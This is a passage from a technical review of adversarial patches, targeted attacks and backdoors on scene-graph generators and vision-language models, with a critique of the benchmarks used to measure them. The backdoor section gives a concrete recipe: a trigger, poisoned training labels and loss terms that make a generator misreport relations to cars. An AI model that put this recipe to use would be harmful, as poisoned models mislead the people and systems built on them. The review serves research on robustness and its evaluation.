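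If the maximum covers only the 50 actual predicates, the floor of 0.02 disappears, because the patch can move nearly all the probability to "no relation" and $L_r$ can approach zero. This version better fits Ma and colleagues' description of VRAP as eliminating relations. Even then, a successful attack removes an edge, such as cup-on-table, from the generated scene graph. It doesn't add a false relation, so it wouldn't meet the conditions for a relation attack.

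A patch can also lower the relation loss $L_r$ without specifically targeting relations. The predicate scores depend on the objects' features and labels, so a patch that makes the cup unrecognisable will often lower $L_r$. For example, if the generator relabels the cup as something that rarely appears with tables, $z_{ij}$ favours "on" less strongly.

### The scene-graph results

Ma and colleagues tested the patch on the three standard scene-graph tasks, which give the generator boxes and labels (PredCls), boxes only (SGCls) or nothing (SGDet). Recall@100 was as follows:

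| | PredCls | SGCls | SGDet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without patch | 67.97 | 40.05 | 37.24 |
| With VRAP | 67.83 | 37.35 | 32.98 |
| Fall, in points | 0.14 | 2.70 | 4.26 |
| Share of score lost | 0.2% | 6.7% | 11.4% |

The loss is close to zero when the generator only has to predict the predicate, and it grows as the generator has to do more of the object recognition itself, as one would expect from an attack on recognition.

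A rough calculation shows that a loss of under three points in object label accuracy could account for the whole fall in SGCls. Dividing the SGCls score by the PredCls score gives an estimate of how often both labels in a triplet are right, and this falls from 59% to 55%. If errors in the two labels are independent, each label is right about 77% of the time without the patch and 74% with it. These figures are approximate because labels and predicates aren't really independent.

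Missed objects do even more damage in SGDet, because one object can take part in many triplets. In an attack-free example from Zellers and colleagues, the detector failed to find a house, so the generator missed five relations.

The scores don't show that the patch mainly damaged relations. They also don't rule out damage to relations, because the PredCls score may be a poor measure of it.

### What the PredCls score could have missed

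Zellers and colleagues tested how much the image helps a generator predict relations when the object labels are already given. Their frequency baseline outputs the predicate that occurred most often with each pair of labels in the training data. For (cup, table), it would output "on" every time. The correct predicate was the most frequent one 70% of the time and among the five most frequent 97% of the time.

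The next table gives Recall@100 for this baseline and for versions of MOTIFS. The baseline shown here also requires the two boxes to overlap.

| | PredCls | SGCls | SGDet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency baseline (Zellers and colleagues) | 62.2 | 32.9 | 30.1 |
| MOTIFS (Zellers and colleagues) | 67.1 | 36.5 | 30.3 |
| MOTIFS, ordinary prediction (Tang and colleagues) | 67.9 | 39.9 | 36.9 |
| MOTIFS, bias removed (Tang and colleagues) | 51.4 | 29.9 | 20.3 |

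On PredCls, the full model is only 4.9 points better than the baseline, which chooses predicates without using the image. Without the overlap rule, the baseline scores 64.1 and the gap shrinks to 3.0 points. In PredCls, the patch can't change $z_{ij}$, so the generator can still predict "on" from the labels.

Generators make such guesses on ordinary pictures too. *Recovering the Unbiased Scene Graphs from the Biased Ones* (2021) gives an example of MOTIFS predicting that a fork is on a plate when it isn't, because the training data contain so many forks on plates. Tang and colleagues show their ordinary model predicting that a girl is holding a kite that she isn't touching.

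However, the language prior doesn't fully explain a fall of only 0.14 points. If the patch had forced the generator to rely entirely on label statistics, its score should have dropped roughly four to six points, towards the baseline. Either the patch did little to the visual evidence for predicates, or the damage didn't show up in Recall@100.

The measure can miss a drop in the generator's confidence. When a generator may report only one predicate per pair, a list of 100 triplets can hold all 90 ordered pairs in a picture with ten objects. Zellers and colleagues report that 78% of their pictures had fewer than 100 candidate relations. In such pictures, confidence doesn't affect the score. If the patch lowers "on" from 0.70 to 0.40 and "on" is still the most likely predicate, cup-on-table stays in the list and counts as correct. VRAP's relation loss is meant to lower that confidence, so it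 could succeed without changing the score.

The same problem affects "no relation". Tang and colleagues explain that their generator has to name an actual predicate for every valid pair to fill the list. Even if the patch moved 95% of the probability to "no relation", the scoring would skip that label and use the most probable remaining predicate, which might well still be "on". It would be more informative to report $L_r$ itself on test pictures, with the true boxes and labels supplied, before and after adding the patch.

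Common predicates also dominate Recall@100, so Tang and colleagues avoided it in their main results. With ordinary prediction, their MOTIFS model had a mean Recall@100 of only 15.8 on PredCls, and they note that models of this kind never recover predicates such as "parked on" and "laying on". Recall for these predicates is already zero, so an attack can't lower it.

Their method for removing bias would provide a better test. It computes the predicate scores twice, once normally and once with the objects' features replaced by an average $\bar{x}$ from the training set, while keeping the labels and surroundings the same. It then subtracts one from the other:

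$$y_{ij}(x, v, z) - y_{ij}(\bar{x}, v, z) = W_x\,(x_{ij} - \bar{x}).$$

The subtraction cancels the contribution of the object labels, so the prediction depends mainly on what the objects look like. If VRAP had damaged those visual features, the scores of a generator that predicts this way should drop much more than those of one that can also use the labels. The scores Ma and colleagues report on clean images almost match those of Tang and colleagues' ordinary predictions and are far from those of the debiased ones, so their test seems to have included the language prior. Rerunning it with the subtraction would require no new patch or retraining.

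A more recent method, *CAGE-SGG* (2026), could help select the test cases. It checks whether a predicted relation depends on visual evidence by altering the scene in ways that should break the relation, such as disturbing the area where one object rests on another, and in ways that should preserve it. If the model still predicts "on" after both kinds of change, the prediction probably comes from the labels. Researchers could exclude such object pairs before measuring a patch's effect on the others.

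### Captions and answers

The patch's effect on captions is a better test of Ma and colleagues' main claim, since VRAP is meant to transfer. For comparison, they also attacked the captioning model with DR, which has no term for relations or objects.

| | Without attack | VRAP | DR |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIDEr | 146.49 | 138.62 | 138.16 |
| SPICE | 25.48 | 24.20 | 24.30 |

DR and VRAP each lowered both CIDEr and SPICE by about 5%. DR lowered CIDEr by 0.46 points more than VRAP did, and VRAP lowered SPICE by 0.10 points more than DR did. These differences are small enough that a different set of random patch positions might reverse them. The caption scores therefore don't support Ma and colleagues' conclusion that VRAP transfers significantly better than earlier methods.

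SPICE covers relations, but its overall score combines them with objects and attributes, so an advantage of 0.10 points could come from any of the three.

Lu and colleagues designed DR to make a faint change to the whole picture, whereas VRAP makes an unrestricted change to a small square. DR's score therefore depends on how well it adapts to a patch, and its tie with VRAP doesn't prove that the two losses are equally good. Still, the tie casts some doubt on the idea that targeting relations is what makes an attack transfer across tasks, since DR worked about as well by evening out the features of an image classifier.

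For question answering, Ma and colleagues give illustrated examples but no accuracy figures. The examples show that the patch can change an answer, but not how often it does so or whether the model still recognised the objects when it got a relation wrong.

### A random patch and a patch without the relation loss

Ma and colleagues don't report results for a random patch, so the falls in CIDEr (7.87 points), SGCls and SGDet each combine the effect of the trained pattern with the effect of putting any patch in the image.

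This control was familiar by then. *ImageNet-Patch* (2022), a dataset for testing image classifiers, had compared adversarial patches with random ones a year earlier.

More recent results suggest that the missing control could matter a lot. Zhang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Wearable Logo, Silent Hijack*, recoloured company logos so that CLIP would misclassify the picture, then tested the altered pictures on six VLMs. A language model scored the captions from 0 to 100. On ordinary colour photographs, the optimised logos lowered the score by 11.3 points on average, and random patches lowered it by 6.7. More than half of the damage to captions might therefore have occurred without optimisation. For question answering, scores fell by an average of 4.6 points with the logos and 1.9 with random patches.

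Zhang and colleagues also tested Unified Patch, an older attack that optimises the shape of a patch. It lowered the caption scores by 1.7 to 7.8 points, but the random patches lowered them more on all six models. Without that control, the drop would have looked like successful transfer. Each method used its own settings, so the patches may have differed in size.

*Black-Box Adversarial Patch Attacks on VLAs via Ancestor VLM Exploitation* (2026), which studies models that control robots, includes both random and blank patches and measures success relative to the random one. On tasks with many steps, which can fail for many other reasons, the optimised patch did relatively little more harm than a random patch.

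VRAP also needs a test without the relation loss, which Ma and colleagues don't report. A patch trained on $L_d$ alone, with the same size, positions and number of training steps, would show what $L_r$ adds. If that patch lowered CIDEr and SPICE as much as the full VRAP patch, the relation loss would have contributed nothing to the transfer. A patch trained on $L_r$ alone would also be informative, particularly if captions got worse while the captioning model still named the right objects. Without these comparisons, even a large advantage over DR could have come from a better detection loss.

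### Later work

As of late 2026, VRAP appears to have no published replication and no direct successor, meaning another patch trained on a scene-graph generator and tested on captions and answers. Later researchers have looked for transfer between tasks in other ways, mostly without relations.

*Enhancing Cross-Prompt Transferability in Vision-Language Models through Contextual Injection of Target Tokens* (Yang, Tang and colleagues, 2024) cites VRAP only in a list of work on transfer between tasks. Its attack alters a picture so that a VLM gives the same chosen answer to many prompts. The loss raises the probability of the target word in the answer and at the positions of the visual tokens and the prompt. With a pixel bound of 16/255 on BLIP-2, the attack succeeded on 93.0% of classification prompts, 85.6% of captioning prompts and 71.9% of questions, averaged over 21 targets. The targets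 were words such as "dog", "green" and "sorry", and none was a relation.

Lin, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Two Sides of the Same Coin*, make an attack work across tasks by changing how the model identifies an object. They alter only the box around the object, average the encoder's vectors for the patches inside it, and move that average towards the name of a different object and away from the original name. A search that keeps and recombines the best candidates helps the attack avoid getting stuck. The altered picture misleads Florence-2, OFA and UnifiedIO-2 in captioning, object detection, region labelling and object localisation. This is easier than transferring a patch from a scene-graph generator to a separate captioning model, because each of these models handles all the tasks with one network and the attacker has access to its gradients. But it shows that a shared representation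 of objects can be enough to carry an attack from one task to another.

The recoloured logos are closer to VRAP's setting, because Zhang and colleagues optimised them only for classification, not captioning. The target object still appeared as part of the scene in 29.9% of captions for ordinary photographs. *InfraQR* (2026) likewise found that a patch optimised for classifying infrared images made captions worse on VLMs that were not used to optimise it.

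*Exposing Vulnerabilities in Visible-Infrared VLMs* (2026) reports that its patch reduces question-answering performance more than two other patches do, and treats this as a sign of interference with reasoning. But failures to recognise objects could produce the same drop, as they could with the wrinkled pictures of Hu and colleagues.

Scene-graph generators have themselves become targets. *Understanding Backdoor Attacks in Scene Graph Generation via Global Context Pathway* (2026) studies backdoor attacks, in which an attacker tampers with a model during training so that a hidden trigger later causes errors.

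## Attacks that change only the relation label

To make a generator report that the cup is under the table, an attacker has to raise the score of the false predicate "under" above that of the true one, "on", without changing the labels "cup" and "table". Lowering the generator's confidence in "on", as VRAP's loss does, isn't enough. One published attack steers a generator towards chosen triplets by altering the picture. Another tampers with the generator's training, and the researchers who built it also traced how the false relation reaches the output.

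### Steering a generator towards chosen triplets

Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Attacks on Scene Graph Generation*, alter a picture so that a scene graph generator outputs triplets the attacker has specified. This is a targeted attack whose target is a scene graph instead of a sentence. They apply it to the SGCls and SGDet tasks.

The target graph has to fit the picture. Suppose the attacker borrows a graph from another picture, in which a man rides a horse. In SGCls, the generator receives boxes around the cup, the table and the laptop, and changing the pixels cannot move those boxes to where the man and the horse were. Zhao and colleagues therefore build their targets by relabelling the picture's existing boxes. They then use a two-step weighted attack, which removes predicted objects and triplets that interfere with the target. This presumably helps because a generator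 ranks all its triplets in one list, where remaining true triplets can displace the chosen ones.

However, relabelling a box changes an object. If the cup's box becomes "man", the table's box becomes "horse" and the generator outputs man-riding-horse, the attack succeeds, but the generator has misidentified both objects. The attack controls whole triplets, much as Show-and-Fool controls whole captions, and the object labels can change along with the predicate in both SGCls and SGDet.

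The same method could produce a relation attack if the attacker kept the true object labels and chose cup-under-table as the target. Showing that this works would require the success rate for target graphs that differ from the true graph only in a predicate, and the share of those attacks that leave both object labels correct. A success rate for chosen graphs in general does not give either figure.

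### A backdoor for a single relation

An attacker builds a backdoor into a model by adding a trigger, such as a small coloured patch, to some of the training pictures and changing their labels. The trained model works normally on pictures without the trigger and makes the attacker's chosen error when the trigger appears. An attacker could publish such a model for others to build into their products.

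Earlier backdoors in object detectors attacked recognition, making the detector misname or miss an object that carried the trigger. Chang, Chen and colleagues targeted relations instead in *Understanding Backdoor Attacks in Scene Graph Generation via Global Context Pathway*, a paper for ACM Multimedia in November 2026. Their trigger, a plain green square 32 pixels wide near the bottom-left corner of the picture, is meant to change every relation to a car to "in front of". For example, man-beside-car becomes man-in-front-of-car. The labels "man" and "car" stay the same, as does any triplet that doesn't end in a car.

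To make the training data, Chang and colleagues used 530 Visual Genome pictures, 0.7% of the training set, that each contain at least one relation to a car. They added the green square and changed the predicate in each of those relations to "in front of", leaving all boxes, object labels and other triplets unchanged. They then fine-tuned generators that had already been trained normally.

They did this with two designs, OvSGTR and RelationFormer. RelationFormer uses only pictures, while OvSGTR combines a vision model with a language model. They tested two versions of OvSGTR. The closed-set version learns all 50 predicates in training, while the open-vocabulary version learns 35 and has to recognise the other 15 from their names.

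The square's position in the corner makes the attack harder. A generator predicts the relation between a man and a car largely from the image regions that contain them, and the square is usually outside both. The attacker can't put it on the car because they don't know in advance where the car will be.

### Measuring the backdoor

Chang and colleagues measure utility, attack success and false activation, all with variants of Recall@K.

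Utility is how well the generator still does its ordinary job. Recall on clean pictures measures most of this, but relations to cars are a small part of the test set, so damage to them might barely change the average. They therefore also report recall for those relations alone, and recall for all other relations in pictures that contain the trigger.

Attack success is the share of annotated relations to cars in pictures with the trigger for which the false triplet is among the generator's $K$ most confident predictions. False activation is the same share on clean pictures, excluding pairs whose annotated predicate is "in front of". Without measuring false activation, a generator that always predicts that objects are in front of cars, even when the trigger is absent, would look like a successful backdoor.

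That is roughly what happened when they trained on the altered labels with no other changes. The table gives success and false activation rates at $K=100$, in percent.

| Generator | Training | Attack success | False activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| OvSGTR, open-vocabulary | altered labels only | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| | with ranking term | 53.6 | 14.5 |
| | with ranking and contrastive terms | 59.0 | 0.0 |
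| OvSGTR, closed-set | altered labels only | 12.1 | 12.1 |
| | with ranking term | 21.2 | 20.8 |
| | with ranking and contrastive terms | 43.3 | 0.0 |
| RelationFormer | altered labels only | 21.4 | 21.2 |
| | with ranking term | 29.7 | 29.5 |
| | with ranking and contrastive terms | 48.5 | 4.7 |

When only the labels were altered, the open-vocabulary model learned almost nothing, and the other two learned to predict "in front of" for cars in general. The square made no real difference to any of the three models.

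### The ranking and contrastive terms

The ranking term gets the false triplet into the top $K$. It compares the average score of "in front of" across the pairs that end in a car, $z_{\text{car}}$, with the average top score of the 20 most confident other pairs, $z_{\text{other}}$:

$$L_{\text{rank}} = \max(0,\; m - z_{\text{car}} + z_{\text{other}}).$$

For the open-vocabulary model, Chang and colleagues set the margin $m$ to 3. If $z_{\text{car}}$ is 2 and $z_{\text{other}}$ is 1, the loss is 2, and training pushes the scores apart until they differ by 3. Larger margins generally strengthened the attack but lowered utility and caused more false activations.

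The ranking term rewards a high score for "in front of", whatever causes it. The contrastive term makes the score depend on the square. It raises the score of "in front of" for man-beside-car when the square is present, relative to two kinds of counterexample: the same pair without the square, and pairs that don't involve a car in a picture with the square. If $g$ is a pair's score for "in front of",

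$$L_{\text{con}} = -\log \frac{A}{A+B}, \qquad A = \sum_{\text{cars, trigger}} e^{g/\tau}, \qquad B = \sum_{\text{counterexamples}} e^{g/\tau}.$$

With $\tau = 0.07$, a counterexample whose score is 0.07 higher than another's counts about 2.7 times as much. The loss therefore concentrates on the counterexamples that the generator is most likely to get wrong. In the two OvSGTR models, the sum $B$ includes only the one or three highest-scoring counterexamples, because also penalising easy cases could harm ordinary predictions.

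In the closed-set models, the attack's success depends almost entirely on the contrastive term. Before it was added, success exceeded false activation by less than half a point. Adding it increased the gap to 43.3 points for OvSGTR and 43.8 for RelationFormer.

### Whether the objects stay the same

The next table compares the open-vocabulary OvSGTR before and after the full backdoor training, with percentages for $K$ = 20, 50 and 100.

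| | Clean model | Backdoored model |
|---|---|---|
| Recall, clean pictures | 12.5 / 16.0 / 19.1 | 11.9 / 15.7 / 18.8 |
| Recall of relations to cars, clean pictures | 3.3 / 4.6 / 7.1 | 3.0 / 4.4 / 6.8 |
| Recall of other relations, pictures with trigger | 12.8 / 16.3 / 19.4 | 10.6 / 14.7 / 17.8 |
| Attack success | 0.0 / 0.0 / 0.0 | 27.1 / 46.7 / 59.0 |
| False activation | 0.0 / 0.0 / 0.0 | 0.0 / 0.0 / 0.0 |

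Chang and colleagues ran all these tests in the SGDet setting, where the generator finds and names the objects itself. A false triplet counts as a success only if both boxes and both object labels are right, so pairs in which the generator missed an object count as failures of the attack. The attack succeeded on 59% of the annotated pairs. In those pairs, the generator still identified both objects, such as the man and the car, but linked them with the attacker's predicate. If, hypothetically, it found both objects in 80% of pairs, the success rate among those pairs would be 59/80, or 74%.

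The first column also provides the control that VRAP lacked. The clean model received pictures with the same green square and never reported the false triplet, so covering part of the scene with the square is not enough to cause the error.

This is much better evidence of a relational effect than a fall in Recall@K would be, but the measure only records whether man-in-front-of-car has entered the list, not whether man-beside-car has left it. It also doesn't check that the new relation is false, and a man standing beside a car may also be in front of it. A second experiment helps with this problem by using "lying on" as the target, a relation that would rarely hold between anything and a car. Success minus false activation was 58.4 points for the open-vocabulary OvSGTR and 46.9 for RelationFormer, about the same as with "in front of".

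Recall of other relations fell when the square was present. At $K=20$, the backdoored model found 10.6% of them and the clean model 12.8%, a loss of about a sixth. At $K=100$ the loss was about a twelfth. This may be partly because the false triplets take up places near the top of the list, which would matter more when the list is short. But the generator may also be getting some of the other relations wrong. In one illustrated case, the trigger also produced "in front of" for a bus. Recall can't be used to tell such an error from a true triplet that has dropped down the list.

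The exact size, appearance and position of the trigger matter little. Squares 16, 32 and 64 pixels wide all gave a difference of 59.0 points between success and false activation. The difference was 50.4 points with a black patch, 54.3 with a semi-transparent text watermark and 54.8 when the square was in a randomly chosen corner.

### Replacing the global-context vector

Both generators build the representation from which they predict a predicate out of three vectors,

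$$r_{so} = h_s \,\|\, h_o \,\|\, h_r,$$

where $\|$ stands for combining them. The vectors $h_s$ and $h_o$ describe the two objects in the pair, such as the man and the car. The third, $h_r$, describes the picture as a whole. The generator computes it by attending to all parts of the image, including the corner with the green square. Chang and colleagues suspected that the trigger worked through this global-context vector.

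They tested this with the kind of intervention that Song and colleagues used for left and right. They ran the backdoored generator on a picture with the square and again on the same picture without it. Then they put the clean $h_r$ into the first run and left $h_s$ and $h_o$ as they were. The difference between success and false activation, in points at $K=100$, changed as follows:

| Generator | Triggered $h_r$ | Clean $h_r$ |
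|---|---|---|
| OvSGTR, open-vocabulary | 59.0 | 0 |
| OvSGTR, closed-set | 43.3 | 0 |
| RelationFormer | 43.8 | 1.0 |

With "lying on" as the target, the swap lowered the difference to 0 for the open-vocabulary OvSGTR and 0.2 for RelationFormer, which Chang and colleagues give as reductions of 100% and 97%. Recall of other relations held steady or improved, so the swap didn't suppress the attack by disabling relation prediction altogether.

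This is causal evidence, because the error disappeared when the researchers changed only one vector. Both object vectors still came from the picture with the square, so the error should have survived if the square had produced "in front of" by altering what the generator extracted about the man or the car. In these models, then, a false relation can come from a part of the network that isn't responsible for identifying the objects. Consistent with this, when the researchers blended the two versions of $h_r$, the attack weakened as the clean share increased.

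The error seems to depend on the object vectors $h_o$ as well as on $h_r$. Since $h_r$ describes the whole picture, it can indicate that the square is present, but it can't by itself identify the pairs that end in a car. That information presumably comes from $h_o$. The experiment shows only that the trigger's signal arrives through $h_r$.

Attention maps support the same conclusion but are weaker evidence. Over 1,000 pictures, the share of the global vector's attention on the square in OvSGTR's last layer rose from 0.17% in the clean model to 7.7% in the backdoored one. In RelationFormer, the share fell slightly in the last layer, from 0.63% to 0.57%, but rose from 0.44% to 15.3% in the layer before, so someone looking only at the last layer would have missed the increase.

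Chang and colleagues also kept the trigger out of $h_r$ during training, so that the backdoor would have to develop elsewhere. In the open-vocabulary OvSGTR, attack success fell to nearly zero and ordinary recall also dropped. The closed-set OvSGTR still learned the attack, but its recall fell substantially. RelationFormer learned it with little or no loss in attack success or recall. The backdoor therefore acts through the global vector when it can, but at least one design offers another route. When the trigger can't act through $h_r$, its signal has to come through the object vectors, which can apparently carry it without making the generator misname the objects.

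For the same reason, removing the global pathway from a generator wouldn't reliably prevent such attacks. The swap isn't a practical defence either, because it requires a copy of the picture without the trigger.

### From scene graphs to captions and answers

The backdoor requires control over training. A green square does nothing to an untampered generator, so a picture that contains one isn't an adversarial example in the usual sense. The experiments show that a generator can learn to get one relation wrong when the square is present while still naming the objects. They don't show that someone who can only change pixels could cause the same error in a properly trained generator, or that such an attack would work the same way.

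Chang and colleagues also tested only scene graphs. They mention captioning and question answering as uses for these graphs, but didn't test the false triplets in a system for either task. Most current VLMs have no scene-graph stage and no separate vector like $h_r$, so neither the attack nor the intervention applies to them directly.

A false triplet could still reach a VLM's answer if a scene-graph generator were used to check that answer. *RelCheck* (2026) describes a system that corrects a VLM's errors after it has answered. The system gets evidence about relations from RelTR, a generator trained on Visual Genome whose predicates include "on", "next to" and "under". According to *RelCheck*, earlier correction systems used object detectors and question-answering models but no dedicated model of relations. If the generator in such a system had a backdoor, the correction step could replace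 a true relation in the VLM's answer with a false one. The risk depends on how much weight the system gives to the graph when it conflicts with the VLM's answer. One could test this by running the system on the same pictures with and without the trigger and counting the correct relations that it changes.

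## Moving, rotating and blurring the scene

Other researchers test untampered models by visibly changing the picture, for which they move the objects, turn the picture on its side or blur it. These changes test relations fairly only if the correct answer to the question stays the same, which is easy to guarantee in a computer-generated scene and much harder in a photograph.

### Moving objects in a synthetic scene

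CLEVR, a dataset from 2017, contains computer-generated pictures of cubes, spheres and cylinders that differ in size, colour and material. To answer one of its questions, a model has to give the size of the cube to the left of the brown object that is behind the red ball. It has to find the ball, then the brown object, then the cube. By 2022, several models answered more than 95% of CLEVR's questions correctly.

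*Measuring CLEVRness* (Mouselinos, Michalewski and Malinowski, 2022) tested whether such models still answered correctly after the objects had moved. The test is a black-box attack, set up as a game between two programs. An adversary receives a scene and a question and decides how far to move each object, with seven options along each axis, which gives up to $49^{10}$ combinations for a scene with ten objects. Graphics software then renders the new scene, and the model under test answers the same question from the new picture alone.

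The adversary trains by reinforcement learning. It earns 1 point for turning a correct answer into a wrong one and 0.1 for changing an answer that was already wrong. It loses 0.1 if the answer stays the same and 0.8 if the new scene breaks the rules.

Those rules are possible because CLEVR stores each scene as a list of objects and each question as a short program that computes the answer from that list. Mouselinos and colleagues ran the question's program on the rearranged scene and rejected the scene if the correct answer had changed. They also required at least 200 visible pixels per object and a minimum gap between objects along the main directions, so that "left of" was always unambiguous. Another rule kept objects within CLEVR's usual boundaries. Without it, the adversary stretched the scene until everything looked tiny, and models mistook large objects for small ones, which is a recognition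 error.

Software computes the correct answer from the scene's known contents, so the test doesn't depend on annotators' judgment. The object names also reveal little about the answer, since a cube is about as likely to be left of a sphere as right of it.

Mouselinos and colleagues trained adversaries on sets of 10, 100 or 1,000 questions, with 30 runs for each size. The table gives accuracy in percent for the smallest and largest sets.

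| Model | All of CLEVR, no attack | Sets of 1,000, average | Sets of 10, average | Sets of 10, worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAN | 72.1 | 70.2 | 61.8 | 28.0 |
| FiLM | 96.2 | 93.8 | 83.9 | 48.0 |
| Relation Network | 93.2 | 90.5 | 80.5 | 47.0 |
| IEP | 96.9 | 94.1 | 84.3 | 48.0 |
| TbD | 99.1 | 98.0 | 94.0 | 69.0 |
| MDETR | 99.7 | 98.5 | 93.7 | 60.0 |
| State-Input Transformer | 96.8 | 95.7 | 89.3 | 77.0 |

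The attack weakens as the sets grow, because one adversary has to find moves that work for many different scenes. These results come from an adversary that takes the list of objects as input. An adversary trained on pixels was much less effective, and on sets of ten it never fooled TbD or MDETR.

The figures in the last column match the share of answers that survived the attack multiplied by the model's accuracy on all of CLEVR. For FiLM, that is 0.5 × 96.2, or 48.1. This can't be its accuracy on the ten questions, which would be a multiple of 10%. FiLM had answered all ten correctly before the attack, so it probably got five right afterwards.

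### Recognition or reasoning in CLEVR

Mouselinos and colleagues checked whether moving the objects had made them harder to recognise. A separate object detector found the same number of objects, with the same properties, before and after the moves. This shows that the pictures were still clear, but not that the tested models recognised the objects. MDETR is more informative because it reports the objects it detects. In the illustrated failures, it identified every object but still answered incorrectly.

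The State-Input Transformer provides the best evidence that not all errors come from misrecognising objects. Its input is a list of the objects with their exact properties and positions instead of a picture, so it can't misrecognise anything. The adversary still lowered its average accuracy from 96.8% to 89.3% on sets of ten, often by moving objects close together. At least in this model, the errors come from how it uses the positions or carries out the steps of the question.

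TbD builds a sequence of steps from the question, and its attention maps show where such a failure might occur. In two illustrated cases, a very small sample, the maps were the same before and after the move until the last step, when attention spread to objects irrelevant to the answer.

These errors still don't count as object-preserved relation errors, because the scene has changed and the model usually answers with a number, a property, or yes or no, not a relation that can be checked. Questions about how many objects there are, or whether one exists, were the most vulnerable. They often take several steps, and a model could get the relations right but miscount, so the results are better evidence about multi-step reasoning than about single relations.

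In a small survey with 20 examples of moved scenes, people recognised 91% of the cases in which the answer had stayed the same and 95% of those in which it had changed.

CLEVR's synthetic scenes, however, have only three shapes and no clutter, and their relations are purely spatial, with nothing like "holding" or "riding". CLEVR also lacks a language prior, which makes the test cleaner but less like one with photographs. All seven models were trained for CLEVR alone and work differently from current VLMs. When Mouselinos and colleagues trained the Relation Network on the moved scenes, it became only marginally more robust.

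### Rotating photographs

Objects in a photograph are harder to rearrange, so researchers usually alter the whole picture. In *When Relations Break*, Shin, Sridhar and colleagues (2026) rotated photographs by 90 degrees and, in separate tests, added noise or blur. They then asked VLMs questions from three benchmarks, MMRel, R-Bench and Reefknot.

About half of the yes/no questions in *MMRel* concern spatial relations (only left, right, on or over, and under). The rest concern actions and comparisons such as size. For each true spatial statement, the benchmark includes a false one with the two objects swapped, so "yes" and "no" are equally common. A language model wrote R-Bench's questions from human captions, and they cover actions as well as positions. According to *Evaluating and Analyzing Relationship Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models*, the correct answer is "yes" for 5,134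 (65%) of R-Bench's 7,883 questions about whole pictures.

*Reefknot* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, 2024) took triplets from Visual Genome and divided their relations into "perceptive" ones, such as "on" and "behind", and "cognitive" ones, such as "eating" and "watching". The perceptive relations were harder for models even in unaltered pictures. GPT-4o got 41% of the multiple-choice questions about them wrong, compared with 12% for cognitive relations.

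Shin and colleagues used a selection of questions from each benchmark. The table shows accuracy in percent before and after a clockwise quarter turn.

| Benchmark | GPT-5.1 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reefknot, yes/no | 76.61 → 73.03 | 75.41 → 71.73 | 72.25 → 65.20 |
| Reefknot, multiple choice | 88.51 → 82.61 | 86.08 → 80.92 | 80.08 → 73.33 |
| R-Bench | 80.15 → 78.51 | 75.97 → 48.93 | 79.69 → 72.74 |
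| MMRel | 89.83 → 58.82 | 90.87 → 53.25 | 64.03 → 30.45 |

Shin and colleagues treat the falls of 31 to 38 points on MMRel as relation hallucination, arguing that people mentally turn a picture upright and so still see the same relations. That is reasonable for a cup on a table or a man riding a horse, but less so for "left of". If a cup is to the left of a laptop, a clockwise quarter turn puts it above the laptop in the picture. "Is the cup to the left of the laptop?" then has two defensible answers, depending on whether the user means the original scene or the picture as shown, but the benchmark accepts only "yes". Shin and colleagues don't report asking people the same questions.

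A model could lose most of those points without making new mistakes about what the picture shows. A model that correctly reads every turned picture as shown would answer "no" both when asked whether the cup is left of the laptop and when asked whether the laptop is left of the cup. The benchmark would mark the first answer wrong and the second right, so the model would score 50% on such questions. If all 1,632 MMRel questions in the study were spatial, its total would be 50%. If the mix were the same as in the whole benchmark, and the model got 90% of the other questions right, its total would be about 69%. GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro both score between these figures. Shin and colleagues don't give the mix or separate results for each type of relation, so it isn't clear how much of the drop is due to error.

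Claude's 30.45% is harder to explain. On a balanced set of yes/no questions, guessing or always answering "no" would give about 50%. Either the selected questions were unbalanced, or Claude systematically gave the opposite of the expected answer, or many of its replies were neither "yes" nor "no" and counted as wrong. The raw answers would show which of these happened. Claude also scored about 26 points below the other two models on the upright pictures, although it did nearly as well as GPT-5.1 on R-Bench.

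The Reefknot results are better evidence that rotation causes real errors, because turning a picture doesn't change whether a boy is eating or sitting behind a sofa. Rotation lowered accuracy on Reefknot by 3.6 to 7.1 points. On R-Bench, Gemini lost 27 points, but GPT-5.1, Claude and five open models lost no more than 7. Gemini's result is therefore an outlier, and it also needs checking against the model's raw answers.

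DeepSeek-Janus, one of the open models, scored exactly 64.66% on R-Bench whether the picture was upright, turned clockwise or turned anticlockwise. That score is almost equal to the share of R-Bench questions whose answer is "yes", so the model probably answered "yes" every time. If it did, its constant score is not evidence that it is robust to rotation.

*Seeing Across Views* (2025) describes a cleaner test with pictures from robots' cameras. It flips most of the camera views upside down but uses questions whose correct answers don't change. Strong models still lost accuracy. The accuracy of smaller models such as GPT-4.1 mini hardly changed, but they had answered only about 7% to 9% of one type of spatial question correctly before the flip, so their accuracy had little room to fall.

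### Turning the picture back

Shin and colleagues tried two remedies for rotation, using GPT-5.1 and Reefknot. Telling the model in the prompt that the picture had been rotated hardly helped. Correcting the picture first worked much better. They turned each picture by 90 or 270 degrees at random and used a small separate model to detect its orientation, which it did correctly more than 99% of the time. GPT-5.1 then answered questions about the corrected pictures. The accuracy figures, in percent, were:

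| Reefknot questions | Original pictures | After correction |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice, perceptive | 74.09 | 73.84 |
| Multiple choice, cognitive | 95.36 | 95.04 |
| Yes/no, perceptive | 72.04 | 71.59 |
| Yes/no, cognitive | 80.64 | 80.14 |

All four scores are within about half a point of the originals. Shin and colleagues conclude that their remedies bring only partial improvements, but for rotation this one recovers almost all of the loss. This is to be expected, because it gives the model nearly all the original pictures back. The remedy is useful for photographs taken sideways, but it doesn't make GPT-5.1 any better at reading rotated pictures.

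The prompt's failure fits with other evidence that VLMs are poor at mentally rotating pictures. *RotBench* (Niu, Cho and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models could tell how far a picture had been rotated. On 300 pictures, GPT-4o was right 99% of the time when they were upright, 93% when they were upside down, 69% when they were rotated 90 degrees anticlockwise, and only 19% when they were rotated 270 degrees. GPT-5, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro also couldn't reliably tell 90-degree rotations from 270-degree ones, while people averaged more than 97% at every angle on a smaller set. Giving the models captions or scene graphs didn't consistently help.

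Rotation also turns objects in addition to moving them, and a rotated cup may simply be harder to recognise. An experiment in *Where Do Vision-Language Models Get Left and Right?* avoids this by changing only the position codes that mark where each image patch belongs.

### Noise and blur

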